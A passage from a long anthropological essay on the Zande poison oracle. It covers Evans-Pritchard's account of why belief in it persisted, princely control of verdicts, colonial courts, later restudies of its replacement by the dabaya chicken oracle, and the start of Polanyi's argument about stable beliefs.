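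The length of the list makes the explanation look stronger than it is. The reasons overlap, and Evans-Pritchard does not say which of them were necessary for the belief to survive. One of them, "They do not test their medicines", comes close to repeating the question. Many of the reasons would apply equally well to practices that work. A farmer who always weeds his field does not learn what it would yield unweeded, and he too probably learned to weed from his parents. Such reasons can explain why people did not discover that a medicine was useless, but not why they adopted it.

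### What Azande doubted

Evans-Pritchard says in the list that Azande were not inclined to experiment, but in his chapter on the poison oracle he says they did act experimentally, within their mystical ideas. The two statements are compatible because the trials showed that a powder could kill some birds and spare others, but not that it killed the right ones.

Azande also trusted some owners' poison more than others'. Men spoke of "my benge" and of someone else's, and they considered one prince's poison entirely reliable and another's less so. According to Evans-Pritchard, they based these opinions partly on whether later events bore out the verdicts, and partly on what the king's oracle had declared. Even if every owner's powder gave random answers, some owners would still have had a run of good luck. Azande would credit such an owner with care over the taboos, and his reputation would strengthen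 the belief that properly kept poison told the truth.

The Azande also suspected people of cheating. They said a man could do so with the rubbing-board, and they admitted that someone sent to consult the poison in a dispute might simply kill a chicken and bring back its wing as false evidence. But Evans-Pritchard never heard anyone suggest that an operator had manipulated the poison itself.

Witch-doctors, the specialists who danced at public seances and claimed to reveal witches, gave people more obvious grounds for doubt. Werbner (1973), in *The Superabundance of Understanding*, notes that in Evans-Pritchard's account they gave their revelations in broken sentences and hints, so the audience usually had to guess whom they meant. A witch-doctor or his client could damage an enemy's reputation and later deny having accused him. The questioner at the poison oracle also used plenty of metaphor,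 as Werbner points out, but his companions could see whether the chicken had died.

Azande held the lesser oracles to a looser standard than the poison oracle, which they trusted most and made the most elaborate excuses for. If the termites ate both sticks about equally, people might say the termites had just been hungry. They sometimes blamed a broken taboo or witchcraft, but much less often than when the poison oracle failed. They had never expected a perfectly clear answer from the termites, so an unclear one needed less explaining.

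The Azande suspected particular poison packets, owners and magicians all the time. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's remark that they "had no reason to suspect they might be wrong", quoted by Lombard and colleagues, is true only of the system as a whole. This selective doubt protected the poison oracle, because blaming a failure on bad powder implied that good powder would have answered correctly. Evans-Pritchard similarly says that Azande accepted and even taught scepticism about some medicines, and so trusted the others more.

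They also doubted selectively. A man was slow to accept a verdict that seriously harmed his interests, and he could usually find a reason why the powder had been wrong this time. The same man might cite the oracle when it suited him. If his wife wanted to visit her parents, he could hardly forbid it, but he could say the oracle advised against the journey, and then his in-laws could not object. Evans-Pritchard did not regard this as cheating, since the man really held the beliefs he was using.

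### Which excuses could they have checked?

Azande could have tested several of their explanations, and sometimes they did.

| Explanation | A possible check | What Azande did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong creeper | Store the powder and try it again | Did this after a few months |
| Broken taboo | Repeat the question with powder that only careful men had handled | Usually threw the powder away |
| Witchcraft | Repeat the question on another day | Sometimes did this, and sometimes asked the same powder about witchcraft |
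| Age or repeated use | Give old and fresh powder to similar birds | Watched whether the birds still died, and sometimes added fresh powder |
| Angry ghosts or forest owners | Make the missing gift and try again | Evans-Pritchard describes no such trial |

Like the trials of new powder, these checks could show whether the powder was usable but not whether its answers were true. Asking the suspect powder about witchcraft was an even weaker check, because if witchcraft could corrupt the first answer, it could corrupt this one too. And if the powder's answers were random, they would confirm the witchcraft explanation about half the time.

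Somebody could have tested one implication of these excuses. If broken taboos and bad powder caused many of the contradictions, a careful operator using fresh, approved powder should have had far fewer. A man would have had to count the results of many pairs of tests to find out. Twenty pairs would have required forty chickens, far more than most men owned. Evans-Pritchard reports that nobody was foolish enough to waste good poison on the experiments he asked about. Refusing was sensible thrift for a Zande householder as well as a sign of faith.

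Evans-Pritchard had his own supply of benge, so he was better placed to make the comparison. But his figure of "practically half" covers contradictions in general, and he does not say whether they were less common with carefully kept powder. He showed that Azande could explain the failures, but not whether failures were rarer when the supposed causes were absent.

Two men with separate packets of poison could also have asked both the same question and compared the answers. Evans-Pritchard notes that nobody asked one packet whether another was good. When different oracles disagreed, the higher-ranking one usually prevailed. The poison oracle overruled the rubbing-board, as it did when Kisanga asked about Sueyo, and the king's poison oracle overruled all the others. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, which compares forms of African divination, points out that the king's oracle did not differ from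 the rest in kind or technique. An appeal to it ended the argument but gave no more reliable an answer.

Evans-Pritchard thought this royal authority so important that he doubted the oracle could have kept its prestige in a democratic community, where everyone could produce a verdict to support his own side. He had no such community for comparison, but he did see people consulting the oracle about their private affairs more than twenty years after Gbudwe's death, when government courts ignored its verdicts. Royal backing may have helped establish their trust, but by then they could maintain it without a king to settle every disagreement.

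### The Azande's reasons and Evans-Pritchard's

Evans-Pritchard collected the eight explanations from Azande on different occasions and compiled the list himself. Azande disagreed about some of the explanations. The twenty-two reasons are his own analysis of what Azande failed to notice. He wrote that they had little theory about their oracles and felt no need for any.

He also sometimes supplied a reason that he had not heard. He suggested that the old men who cleaned poisoned chickens before eating them might fear the poison would go on answering its question inside them. He admitted that this was only a possibility, but had no doubt a Zande could give some mystical reason of the kind.

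Some anthropologists have criticised the book more broadly. *Witchcraft and Selfcraft* cites Gillies's suggestion that Evans-Pritchard was still influenced by functionalism, which explains customs by how they help to keep a society going. She thought this had led him to make Zande society look more self-balancing than it was. Max Gluckman often said that Evans-Pritchard had not satisfactorily related Zande thought to how the society was organised.

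Gillies's criticism fits the twenty-two reasons well. Each reason helps to sustain the belief, and Evans-Pritchard did not make a matching list of things that weakened it. He also made the belief look better defended than it may have seemed to any one man by putting so many explanations together. The men discussing Bamina had two or three ideas between them and did not all agree.

Evans-Pritchard's evidence is strongest on what people did after a failure. They postponed the question, replaced the powder or went on to the next chicken. He met people who doubted a particular verdict or packet of powder, but he reports that nobody thought the poison oracle itself was nonsense. He does not say how many people he asked. He had also found that the best way to win their confidence was to take the oracle's verdicts as seriously as they did, which may have affected what they told him.

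## Court practice and colonial records: the princes' hold on the final verdict

Two families who consulted their own oracles about the same quarrel could get opposite answers, and neither had to accept the other's. Before British rule, the prince's court decided whose answer counted, and a few cases went on to the king. Evans-Pritchard knew this procedure mainly from older men's memories.

### From a family's suspects to the king's oracle

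After any death except a small child's, the relatives put the names of suspected witches to a poison oracle in private. If the oracle confirmed a name, they took it to the prince, and one of his officials asked the prince's oracle about the same person. A second confirmation made the accused legally a murderer. The court did not need testimony or an alibi, because Azande thought only a mystical power could detect a mystical act.

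The witch then usually paid compensation at the customary rate. His paternal relatives, in-laws and blood-brothers helped him pay, which Evans-Pritchard attributes to the ordinary duties of kinship rather than to shared guilt. The prince rarely allowed an execution, and only for a second or third killing or the death of somebody important. Either penalty ended the matter. A man who had paid could not prove that he was not a witch, and the family of an executed man had no right to avenge him.

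Azande thought of mangu as a physical substance, a dark swelling at the edge of the liver, and in earlier times they sometimes opened a corpse to look for it. If they found nothing, this cleared the dead man's close paternal relatives. But nobody, not even the family, could get permission to examine a man whom the prince had executed as a witch. An autopsy would not have shown who had caused a death, since no such substance exists. Evans-Pritchard suspected that people were looking at the small intestine at a certain stage of digestion. But an autopsy would have let Azande compare a royal verdict with something they could see, and the court prevented this in the cases where a wrong verdict meant that an innocent man had been executed.

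Occasionally a case went up to King Gbudwe, whose oracle could declare a provincial governor's verdict false. Nobody could appeal against the verdict of Gbudwe's oracle. Zeitlyn, in *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'*, quotes Evans-Pritchard's remark that in legal disputes "the authority of the poison oracle was formerly the authority of the king". Anyone who called the final verdict wrong was therefore contradicting the king.

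The extra levels did give an accused person some protection. If every oracle gave random answers, nobody interfered, and each level insisted on a valid result from two birds, each level would clear half the suspects who reached it. A quarter of the people whom families first named would be found guilty by both the family's oracle and the prince's, and an eighth by all three. (This arithmetic is not Evans-Pritchard's.) But a family whose suspect had gone free could try another name, so a second court lowered the risk for each suspect but did little to lower the chance that somebody would be found guilty. Evans-Pritchard heard of rare cases in which relatives had tried the names of all the adult suspects and the oracle then confirmed a child. His informants said that an old man would then suggest that a witch had held the child in front of himself as a shield.

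Evans-Pritchard gives no figures for how often a prince's oracle rejected a family's suspect. Such figures would help to show whether the princes interfered, since an oracle that gave random results without interference should have rejected about half of the suspects, whatever their rank.

### An adultery case and the accused man's test

A husband who suspected his wife of adultery seldom caught her with a lover. Even if she confessed and named the man, the man could deny it. The husband could tell the prince about other grounds for suspicion, but his case rested mainly on the verdict of his own poison oracle.

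The accused man usually offered to undergo a ngbu, or test, rather than attack the evidence. The court told him to choose a respectable man who served there, and that man put the question to his own oracle on the prince's behalf. The oracle's answer settled the case. According to Evans-Pritchard, Azande considered this the correct way to deal with adultery. The procedure gave the accused some say in who tested him, although he had to choose from the prince's circle.

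In a grave case, a man who had lost a test on chickens could offer to drink the poison himself. If a woman accused a man of adultery with her, he could propose that they both drink it. Princes also occasionally had slave boys drink it in important cases that concerned princes. The boy sat on the ground in a girdle of grass and swallowed the poison mixed with water. The questioner shook bells and spoke to the poison inside him, then told him to get up and fetch a chicken's wing, put it back and fetch it again. If the boy collapsed and the king agreed, the men tried to make him vomit with a sticky mixture of plants and salt, and poured cold water on his face. Evans-Pritchard knew all this only from hearsay, because the Azande no longer gave the poison to people by the time he arrived.

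### One death, two accounts

Once vengeance magic had replaced compensation and executions, two families could hold opposite accounts of the same death. Suppose A died and his relatives made magic to avenge him. When B died some months later, A's relatives concluded from their oracle that the magic had killed him. They considered B a murderer who had got what he deserved, while B's relatives considered him an innocent victim of witchcraft. B's relatives made magic of their own, and in time concluded from their oracle that it had killed C.

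Both families needed the prince's oracle to confirm their own before they could end their mourning, so he could know that the same death had counted as a punishment in one household and as a murder in another. If witches caused practically every death, and another death avenged each one, almost everyone in a complete list of the province's dead would have appeared twice, once as a witch and once as a witch's victim.

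Secrecy kept other people from making such a list. Neighbours could see that a family had put away its bark mourning belts, which meant that the magic had killed someone, but the relatives kept the name between themselves and the prince. Evans-Pritchard writes that a Zande prince regarded no offence as more serious than revealing the royal poison oracle's verdicts.

A's relatives did not have to doubt their own verdict if they saw B's relatives end their mourning too. They could assume that the prince had privately told B's family that B was a witch and could not be avenged. B's family would then have only pretended to avenge him, since nobody wanted to admit to the neighbours that a relative had been a witch.

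When Evans-Pritchard pointed out the contradiction, most Azande replied that a prince would refuse to let a family avenge a man who had died for his own crime. Others suggested that magic and witchcraft might each have contributed to a death, so one family could end its mourning because of the magic while the other began its vengeance because of the witchcraft. They understood his objection, but it did not trouble them. Evans-Pritchard then asked Prince Gangura how he could accept both explanations of the same death. Gangura smiled and admitted that the present system was not perfect.

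Some princes told the anthropologist that they did refuse such requests, but he thought they were lying. He could not check, because a family that had been refused would have pretended otherwise, and the same secrecy kept neighbours from comparing verdicts. A few Azande confided to him that they doubted the honesty of the princes who controlled the oracles, and a few realised that the system contradicted itself. According to Zeitlyn, the royals did not discuss the contradictions they knew about, so these had no consequences.

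The old procedure would have produced fewer such contradictions. When a witch paid compensation or died by the prince's order, people knew who had been at fault, and the witch's relatives could not seek vengeance in turn. Azande already used lethal magic alongside these penalties, so the contradiction may well be older than colonial rule. But the British left magic as the only form of vengeance, which extended the contradiction to nearly every death.

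### Who could get the poison, and who could ask

Evans-Pritchard lists the trip to the Congo to gather the poison among the dangerous or important undertakings that a man should not begin without consulting the oracle. Most young men could not afford the powder and chickens for regular consultations.

A poor man could ask a relative, a blood-brother, an in-law or the prince's deputy to consult the oracle for him, and helping him was one of the main duties of such a relationship. But he had to explain his worries to someone better off and depend on that person's goodwill. Older men could ask their oracle whether a young man had committed adultery and accuse him based on the answer, while he often had no poison to consult the oracle in his own defence. Evans-Pritchard considered control of the oracle one of the main sources of older men's prestige.

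Excluding women from the oracle had a similar effect. Men said that a wife could deceive her husband but not the oracle, and that without it bridewealth would be wasted. If a wife fell ill, she generally had to ask her husband to find out who was bewitching her. She could ask her brother instead, but he was unlikely to name his brother-in-law. Evans-Pritchard never heard of anyone accusing a man of bewitching his wife. Azande explained that no husband would want to harm his wife, since he would lose the most by it. A simpler explanation is that the men who questioned the oracle had little reason to ask whether a husband was to blame.

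Rank also protected people from accusation. Commoners did not dare name governors, deputies, courtiers or military commanders, and Evans-Pritchard writes that their lives would have been worth nothing if they had insulted such men. Usually only a prince accused a wealthy commoner, either for reasons of his own or because another influential man had died. Azande said quietly that some nobles were witches too, but in the past they never asked the oracle about nobles. Even if the birds had died at random, the guilty verdicts would have fallen on people whom others could safely name.

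### War and government

The princes used the oracle for far more than lawsuits. They asked where to place their warriors and when to attack, whom to appoint as governor or deputy, and whether to move the court. They consulted it about disloyal subjects and before accepting gifts and tribute. Under British rule they also asked what the district commissioner was going to do.

Nineteenth-century travellers' accounts also describe rulers who followed the oracle. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, these accounts all agree that the Azande genuinely believed in it. The website retells an incident from 1870, when the German botanist Georg Schweinfurth was travelling with a party of slavers. Because his oracle was unfavourable, a prince called Wando refused to join his allies in attacking the party, and his refusal probably saved it from destruction.

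The website describes this as a case of a chief obeying benge against his own interests, and it may have been. But an unfavourable verdict also gave a prince a respectable reason to stay out of a battle, just as it gave a husband a reason to keep his wife from visiting her parents. To know which was true of Wando, we would need to know what he wanted to do before he consulted the oracle, and a popular retelling of one incident is weak evidence of that.

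### Did the princes control the answers?

There is good reason to think the princes trusted benge. No one could accuse them of witchcraft, but they believed in witches as firmly as anyone and constantly asked the oracle who was attacking them. They especially feared witchcraft from their wives. A prince had no more reason than a householder to cheat when asking who was bewitching him.

The princes also took great trouble over the powder. Each prince chose two or three official operators for their reliability, because a broken taboo could make the oracle condemn the innocent and acquit the guilty. The official who put the questions had to be scrupulously honest and able to keep a secret. Evans-Pritchard notes that this man handled many lawsuits and vengeance tests alone and could have ruined the prince's subjects by giving false reports.

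This last point weakens the usual argument that questioners did not cheat. In a household consultation, the questioner and his friends sat close to the bird and wanted a true answer for themselves. At court, the official was asking about other people's affairs and may have had nobody watching him. Evans-Pritchard based his argument partly on the oracle no longer carrying legal weight, so that nobody could use it for gain, but in Gbudwe's time it still did. A prince could have been honest when he asked about his own health and less so when the verdict decided whether a troublesome subject was liable for a murder.

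Zeitlyn suggests it was no coincidence that such a politically important oracle was hard for its operator to control. The yes-or-no answers left little room for interpretation, so a prince could present a verdict as something he had merely received. Zeitlyn contrasts this with the Mambila of Cameroon, who accept divination with spiders or crabs as evidence in witchcraft cases. They require two respected diviners with no personal involvement, and the chief of the village Zeitlyn studied did not divine at all, which probably made the chief's judgments look more neutral. A Zande prince, by contrast, owned the poison, appointed the men who used it and enforced the result.

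The princes would have gained from this arrangement even if they never falsified a verdict, because people paid to consult their oracles and could not take vengeance without them. In 1935 Evans-Pritchard wrote that the chiefs' power was "based to a great extent upon their control of the oracles". He did see, then, that the oracles supported the rulers, which makes it hard to accept in full the anthropologist Michael Taussig's complaint that Evans-Pritchard missed the power in this kind of knowledge. *Witchcraft and Selfcraft* also finds the complaint too hasty. But Evans-Pritchard was less interested in who lost by the system, and much of what he recorded about poor men, women and wealthy commoners gives more support than his own argument does to the charge that it served domination.

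A prince's own officials were the people most likely to notice if he rigged a verdict, and they were forbidden to talk. The evidence does not show that any particular prince rigged one.

### When the courts stopped listening

The British at first meant to govern through the princes, while allowing the princes' subjects to appeal to a government official. In the early 1920s they took more direct control. The new legal codes did not recognise witchcraft or allow oracle verdicts as evidence, and they outlawed compensation from witches and vengeance magic. Princes could hear cases only in government courts and under supervision. As Gillies explains in her introduction to Evans-Pritchard's book, anyone who disliked a prince's decision could take the dispute to a government court, which treated it as a new case. People still asked for verdicts from the princes' oracles, but no longer saw a reason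 to pay for them.

Evans-Pritchard thought that no European government could punish people for "imaginary offences". The Azande saw this policy as a refusal to deal with murder. In adultery cases, husbands rarely had any evidence that the new courts would accept, and accused men complained that a court could convict them on a woman's word without letting them appeal to the oracle. The princes who presided over these courts applied the imported rules mechanically and without conviction.

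The Azande still trusted the oracle after the British rejected it in law, because a foreign official's refusal to consult it gave them no evidence about whether its answers were true. Evans-Pritchard argued that it was useless to reason against witchcraft beliefs while people still had to act on them every day. He expected little change until the institutions connected with the beliefs had decayed, and gave the example of children who grew up at mission stations and never returned to ordinary village life.

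His own evidence fits this only if the institutions include more than the courts. Families still observed mourning, made vengeance magic and took their verdicts to the prince for confirmation. The prince's approval had lost its legal force, but people still needed it to end their mourning. So belief survived the loss of legal support in the late 1920s, which is a weaker test than surviving without any support from rulers.

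Gillies thinks the Azande responded to the breakdown of the old legal order by adopting magic associations from neighbouring peoples. The ruling Avongara strongly opposed these groups. *The Poison in the Ink Bottle* (Leonardi, 2007) cites the historian Douglas Johnson's different view that the associations began before colonial rule, because people needed protection from the Avongara themselves. If Johnson is right, some of the princes' subjects sought protection from them while the royal oracle still had its full authority.

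Colonial records from nearby Kajo Kaji show how a chief could keep such matters from the government. The Kuku people feared poisoners, and officials struggled to decide whether they were dealing with crime or superstition. Leonardi quotes the conclusion of a 1937 provincial diary that it was "probably certain that some poisoning has been going on". In 1939 a chief heard an accusation against a man called Karibbe, based on an old ink bottle that supposedly held poison. The chief thought it unwise to let the government hear about it, so he told the brothers of the woman concerned to keep the bottle. He said that if anything bad happened to a person named Gune within two months, Karibbe would be responsible.

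The chief's decision made Karibbe's guilt depend on Gune's luck. The decision also shows how little officials could learn from the cases that reached them, since people had good reason to settle the others among themselves. Leonardi adds that when chiefs in the 1930s described how harshly their predecessors had punished poisoners, they were partly expressing their own worries about losing control. The same caution applies to what old Azande men told Evans-Pritchard about the certainty of justice under Gbudwe.

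Belief in mangu faded in South Sudan long after the government courts had stopped recognising it. Braak (2024), in *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, reports that the belief has disappeared among the Azande there, while other kinds of witchcraft and magic (ngua) continue to arise.

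## Restudies: how the poison oracle disappeared and what replaced it

The poison oracle outlasted British rule in the Sudan by more than thirty years. It ended around the 1990s, when fighting in the Congo stopped Azande on the Sudanese side from travelling there for the poison, according to Lombard and colleagues' summary of a finding by the anthropologist Ferenc Markó. Markó, who has done fieldwork among the Azande on and off for two decades, reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* (2024) that people still talk sorrowfully about benge. In its place they use dabaya, a chicken oracle adopted from their neighbours, the Bongo.

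Markó began his fieldwork after benge had ended, so he relied on oral histories, archives and scattered hints in older sources. Evans-Pritchard had similarly depended on older men's memories to describe Gbudwe's courts. People who miss an institution may remember it as better than it was, and they may be more comfortable recalling a shortage of poison than a loss of faith in the oracle.

### Reading a slaughtered chicken

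In the dabaya ("slaughtering") oracle, the operator cuts a chicken's throat, and the answer depends on where the bird dies and how its body, especially the neck, comes to rest. In a conference paper, *New oracles among the Azande* (2026), Markó writes that dabaya resembles benge because both take an answer from a chicken's death, but that they differ in fundamental ways.

With benge, everyone could see whether the bird had lived or died, but with dabaya every bird dies, so somebody has to decide what its position means. That decision can be disputed when the neck is bent only slightly to one side. The operator also holds the bird and makes the cut. Benge's frequent contradictions were the best evidence that nobody controlled it, but they are not evidence that nobody controls dabaya.

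When Azande adopted dabaya, they also lost most of the specific excuses that had protected benge. Five of the eight causes they gave for benge's failures concerned the powder or how someone had gathered it, and none of these can explain a bad dabaya verdict. Witchcraft, sorcery and broken taboos remain possible explanations.

A Zande prince could control the poison oracle partly because good poison was scarce and expensive. Dabaya requires only a knife and a chicken, and a chief today can hardly control the supply of knives. Markó finds that chiefs instead use bureaucratic measures to control dabaya, and that this extends their judicial power over their subjects. According to Braak, the customary courts, where chiefs and other respected local people sit as judges, consider the answers of outside oracles along with testimony and oaths. Oracles have therefore regained some of the legal standing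 that the British took away.

### Accusations without mangu

Bruno Braak went to Yambio, the capital of South Sudan's Western Equatoria State, in 2014 to study family and land disputes, as he describes in the *Introduction* to his book *South Sudan’s Azande during colonialism, war, and displacement* (2026). He and eight local researchers conducted 338 interviews between January and April 2015, mostly in towns. They also sat in on customary court hearings for weeks. After civil war reached the area, he continued his research among Zande refugees in Uganda.

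Braak was badly placed to see magic or divination. He was a young white man lodging with the Catholic church, and he thinks people assumed that he disapproved of witchcraft. He asked to interview a well-known medicine man but was told that the spirits had refused. In three months in Yambio, he never saw a witchdoctor, nor did he see an oracle in use.

Since 2015, nobody Braak interviewed has alleged mangu, and a Zande acquaintance with a keen interest in such things had never heard of a case. Braak compares Evans-Pritchard's book to a study of music based only on the ragtime of the 1920s, a style that has disappeared although people still make music. He does not claim to know why mangu went out of fashion.

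The idea behind mangu may have survived better than the word. Azande now speak of gbegbere ngbaduse, a "bad heart", which can harm another person without a rite, a specialist or even a deliberate wish. This is very close to Evans-Pritchard's description of mangu, although people consider a bad heart less deadly than some medicines. Allen (2007), in *Witchcraft, sexuality and HIV/AIDS among the Azande of Sudan*, found that people in Ezo county feared witches who looked like everyone else but secretly killed those around them. These could have been people with mangu, but Azande speaking English today also use "witchcraft" for ngua, so the English word does not show which they meant.

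Most accusations now concern ngua, of which there are many kinds. Some are used for protection, and specialists have sold medicines against bullets and COVID-19. Others are used to steal or attack. A hunter with soro is said to invisibly remove another person's flesh and use it to improve his luck. Masauro is said to attach itself to an illness such as malaria, so that doctors find real malaria but the patient gets sicker the more they treat it. Anyone who believes this can take a failed treatment as evidence of magic.

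### A husband in the B court

One of Braak's cases began with an unhappy marriage. The husband had not finished paying the bridewealth and suspected his wife of adultery. When she fell ill, her brother accused him of bewitching her. The brother said her underwear had disappeared from the husband's house three times, along with a blouse. Her family had consulted a witchdoctor, who said the husband had taken her things to another specialist to harm her. The brother threatened to kill the husband and his whole family if she died.

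The frightened husband went to the B court, the middle level of the customary courts, and asked to swear on the Bible that he was innocent. The court allowed it, but the marriage did not improve. He later blamed his wife's friends, who had told her that he was dirty and had HIV, which he denied.

Evans-Pritchard had never heard of anyone accusing a man of bewitching his wife. In this case, a wife's brother had consulted a witchdoctor on her behalf and was willing to name her husband as the witch. The husband rejected the witchdoctor's answer, but he still thought his brother-in-law was a witch and feared what he might do. He disputed one verdict without doubting that such verdicts could be true, just as men had done with the verdicts of benge.

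Braak found that when witchcraft was the main issue in a case, the accused usually brought it, hoping to clear his name before someone attacked him. The Bible oath partly serves the purpose that a test by the prince's oracle once served for a man accused of adultery. People believe that lying under this oath brings death. One subchief said that the innocent would not die and the guilty "may die". An accused person who survives could therefore still be guilty, so the oath works only if the accuser accepts it.

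Some chiefs imprison suspects to protect them from angry relatives, but prison does not always keep them safe. In March 2026 the High Court in Yambio jailed a former county commissioner and five others over the 2019 killing of three detainees accused of witchcraft, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Ex-Ezo commissioner, five others jailed for killing suspected sorcerers* (2026).

Other disputes end more gently. After a man called Frank fell ill, his family consulted an oracle and concluded that someone named Moses was responsible. Moses said he had done nothing to Frank, but that his protective magic struck anyone who had a bad heart towards him and might have hit Frank by itself. This let him deny any ill will without calling the oracle wrong, much as accused witches had done in the 1920s.

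### Was the shortage really the cause?

Churches, courts, displacement and the loss of the princes' power all changed Zande life, and any of them might have ended the use of benge. The dates below help to tell these possible causes apart, though the intervals are rough because Markó's date is approximate.

| Change | Date | What happened to benge |
|---|---|---|
| Death of King Gbudwe | 1905 | Lasted about 90 more years |
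| Government courts reject oracle verdicts | Early 1920s | Lasted about 70 more years |
| Resettlement for a colonial cotton scheme | 1940s | Lasted about 50 more years |
| First Sudanese civil war | 1955–1972 | Lasted about 20 years after the war |
| Second Sudanese civil war | 1983–2005 | Ended during the war |

The collapse of princely authority came far too early to be the immediate cause of the oracle's disappearance, but it did end some of the oracle's most prestigious uses. According to the Rift Valley Institute (2024), an oracle's decision was one of the ways a man could claim a precolonial throne. The Azande crowned a king again in 2022, but benge did not return with the monarchy, which Hillary's *This kingdom will not be like the kingdom(s)* describes as a reinvention rather than a copy of the old one.

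The courts are an equally weak explanation. Government judges still refuse to treat magic as a cause of death, but this does not persuade the people who bring the cases. In one case, a man in Nzara confessed that his medicine had caused a fatal traffic accident in Juba, some four hundred kilometres away. The judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. A subchief told Braak he wished someone would hit the judges and human rights officers with a traditional herb so they would learn witchcraft was real.

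The churches' influence is harder to date because they grew throughout the century. They may well have drawn people away from benge, and the Bible oath gave the courts another way to clear a suspect. But Christianity does not explain why Azande adopted another oracle that also used chickens. Several churches now hold intensive prayers against witchcraft, which suggests that many of their members still consider it a real danger.

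The termite oracle is better evidence that the poison oracle disappeared because of a shortage of benge. Braak's research assistants heard that people still used the termite oracle in Yambio and two other places. If the Azande had turned against oracles in general, it should have disappeared too. Benge had to come from the Congo, but neither dabaya nor the termite oracle requires anything from there.

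Displacement is the most serious rival explanation to the shortage because it happened in the same years. War closed the routes to the forest and scattered the men who knew how to gather the poison and give it to chickens. Many Sudanese Azande also fled to Zande areas across the border, so the Congo was not out of reach for everyone. If a comparison showed that Azande living near the creeper kept using benge through the same upheavals, the shortage would be a much more convincing explanation.

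A shortage also does not fully explain why benge did not return. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, made the border region dangerous until about 2013, but by 2014 Yambio was fairly peaceful, with busy markets and Congolese refugees nearby. A boy who had learned to operate the oracle before the war would by then have been well into middle age, and people had dabaya, another oracle that was easier to use. The war probably ended the use of benge, and lost skills and the convenience of dabaya may have kept it from coming back.

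Benge contradicted itself in about half of Evans-Pritchard's double tests, yet the Azande went on using it for some sixty years after he left. They then began asking similar questions through dabaya, in which chickens are killed in a different way. These changes did not require anyone to discover that benge's answers were worthless. The Azande may not trust dabaya as much as they trusted benge, but they kept the assumption that a chicken's death could reveal who was causing harm.

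### War, calm and public accusations

Markó argues that public accusations of witchcraft increase in times of upheaval. People then have a greater need for a powerful oracle to decide which accusations are true. In calmer times, he says, witchcraft and magic retreat into private life.

The British had banned the public procedure, so people would have had to act secretly whether times were calm or not. The shift from the princes' courts to secret vengeance magic after the turbulent nineteenth century is therefore weak evidence that calm encourages secrecy. The colonial period was not especially calm either. The Zande Scheme, a cotton scheme, forced some two hundred thousand people in the region to move. Conrad Reining, a student of Evans-Pritchard's who worked there in the early 1950s, found that Azande of every rank felt they had lost control of their lives.

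Braak's evidence is also mixed. Chiefs told him that witchcraft was among the most common problems in their communities, although Yambio was relatively peaceful at the time. Markó could reply that these communities had just come through decades of war. Without an agreed measure of upheaval, almost any period in the past century could count as turbulent, which makes the claim hard to test.

Court records are not a reliable count of accusations. Clerks often left witchcraft out of a case that was officially about land, money or marriage. People also hesitated to publicly accuse anyone rich or powerful.

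The number of public cases depends on what chiefs do as well as on what people fear. The Azande king has said that traditional leaders arrested more than 40 people accused of witchcraft, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Azande Kingdom’s traditional leaders arrest 40 people involved in witchcraft*. In Radio Tamazuj's *Suspect detained for allegedly using sorcery to kill Ibba paramount chief*, a senior chief says anyone caught practising it should get two years in prison without bail. A campaign like this could produce more public cases even if fear had not increased. Markó's own finding that chiefs are extending their power through dabaya supports this alternative explanation.

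### Which criticisms of Evans-Pritchard matter here?

Markó adds to the complaints about too much order and too little colonial history, arguing that Evans-Pritchard made the oracles seem timeless and paid too little attention to power. Evans-Pritchard knew about some of these problems. Braak notes that he acknowledged the colonial changes in prefaces and footnotes and admitted that his picture was more coherent than the life he saw. He also came to regard his books as historical texts. But the prefaces and footnotes do little to correct the impression left by hundreds of pages in the present tense.

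In *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, Peter Geschiere, an anthropologist known for his work on witchcraft in Africa, still admires the clarity of Evans-Pritchard's book and the quality of its fieldwork. But he was surprised by how much order witchcraft and oracles brought to Zande society in Evans-Pritchard's account, because recent studies of witchcraft emphasise uncertainty and disorder. He connects the book's emphasis on order with the anthropologists of the time, who wanted to show, against Western prejudice, that other cultures had a coherence of their own.

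In Evans-Pritchard's work, the detailed cases, such as the discussion of Bamina's future, often support Geschiere better than the general statements do. The cases weaken the idea that Azande had a ready-made system for explaining failures, but the failures were still real.

Evans-Pritchard's reliance on a reconstructed past mainly affects his account of the princes' courts. His evidence for the second test, the dead birds and the frequent contradictions is much more reliable, because he saw them himself.

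Evans-Pritchard's colonial sponsorship casts most doubt on his evidence where people had something to hide. The government that paid him had outlawed vengeance magic, so princes had good reason to be careful about what they told him. They had less reason to mislead him about whether a chicken had died, especially when he supplied the poison. The sponsorship's effect on what people said about their doubts is harder to judge. A sceptical Zande might have expected a European to agree with him, though perhaps not a European who followed the oracle himself.

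Markó's complaint about timelessness is justified, because Evans-Pritchard explained how Azande forgave benge for its mistakes but not how they would choose another oracle if they lost it. Azande had adopted magic associations from neighbouring peoples before, so borrowing dabaya was less of a break than a reader of the 1937 book might expect. Markó also points out that nobody has done a serious ethnographic restudy of Zande witchcraft, whereas the Nuer, whom Evans-Pritchard also made famous, have been restudied. The account of how dabaya replaced benge therefore depends heavily on Markó's fieldwork.

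## Philosophical argument: whether the Azande reasoned badly

War ended the use of benge in South Sudan, and no argument against it had ever come close to doing so. Philosophers have asked whether argument should have been enough to end it. If the Azande reasoned badly, other people can treat their case as a curiosity. But if they reasoned much as scientists do, reasoning well does not stop people from trusting a worthless source.

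### Polanyi on the stability of beliefs

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, used the Azande as his main example of a belief that survives contrary evidence. In *The Stability Of Beliefs*, Polanyi (1952) distinguished beliefs that people openly declare, as in a creed, from implicit beliefs, which they hold by using a set of concepts to interpret events. Declared beliefs are easy to doubt, but implicit ones are harder to question because people have to phrase the question in the same concepts. He described three ways such a system withstands doubt.

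Circularity is one reason such beliefs survive objections. People meet each objection with other beliefs in the system, which they are not questioning at that moment. Polanyi compared this to a dictionary, which defines every word using other words. Zande vengeance worked in the same way. Relatives took a death as proof of witchcraft and responded with magic. The poison oracle then confirmed that the magic had killed the witch, and the king's oracle confirmed that verdict. Anyone who doubted one step would find the others supporting it.

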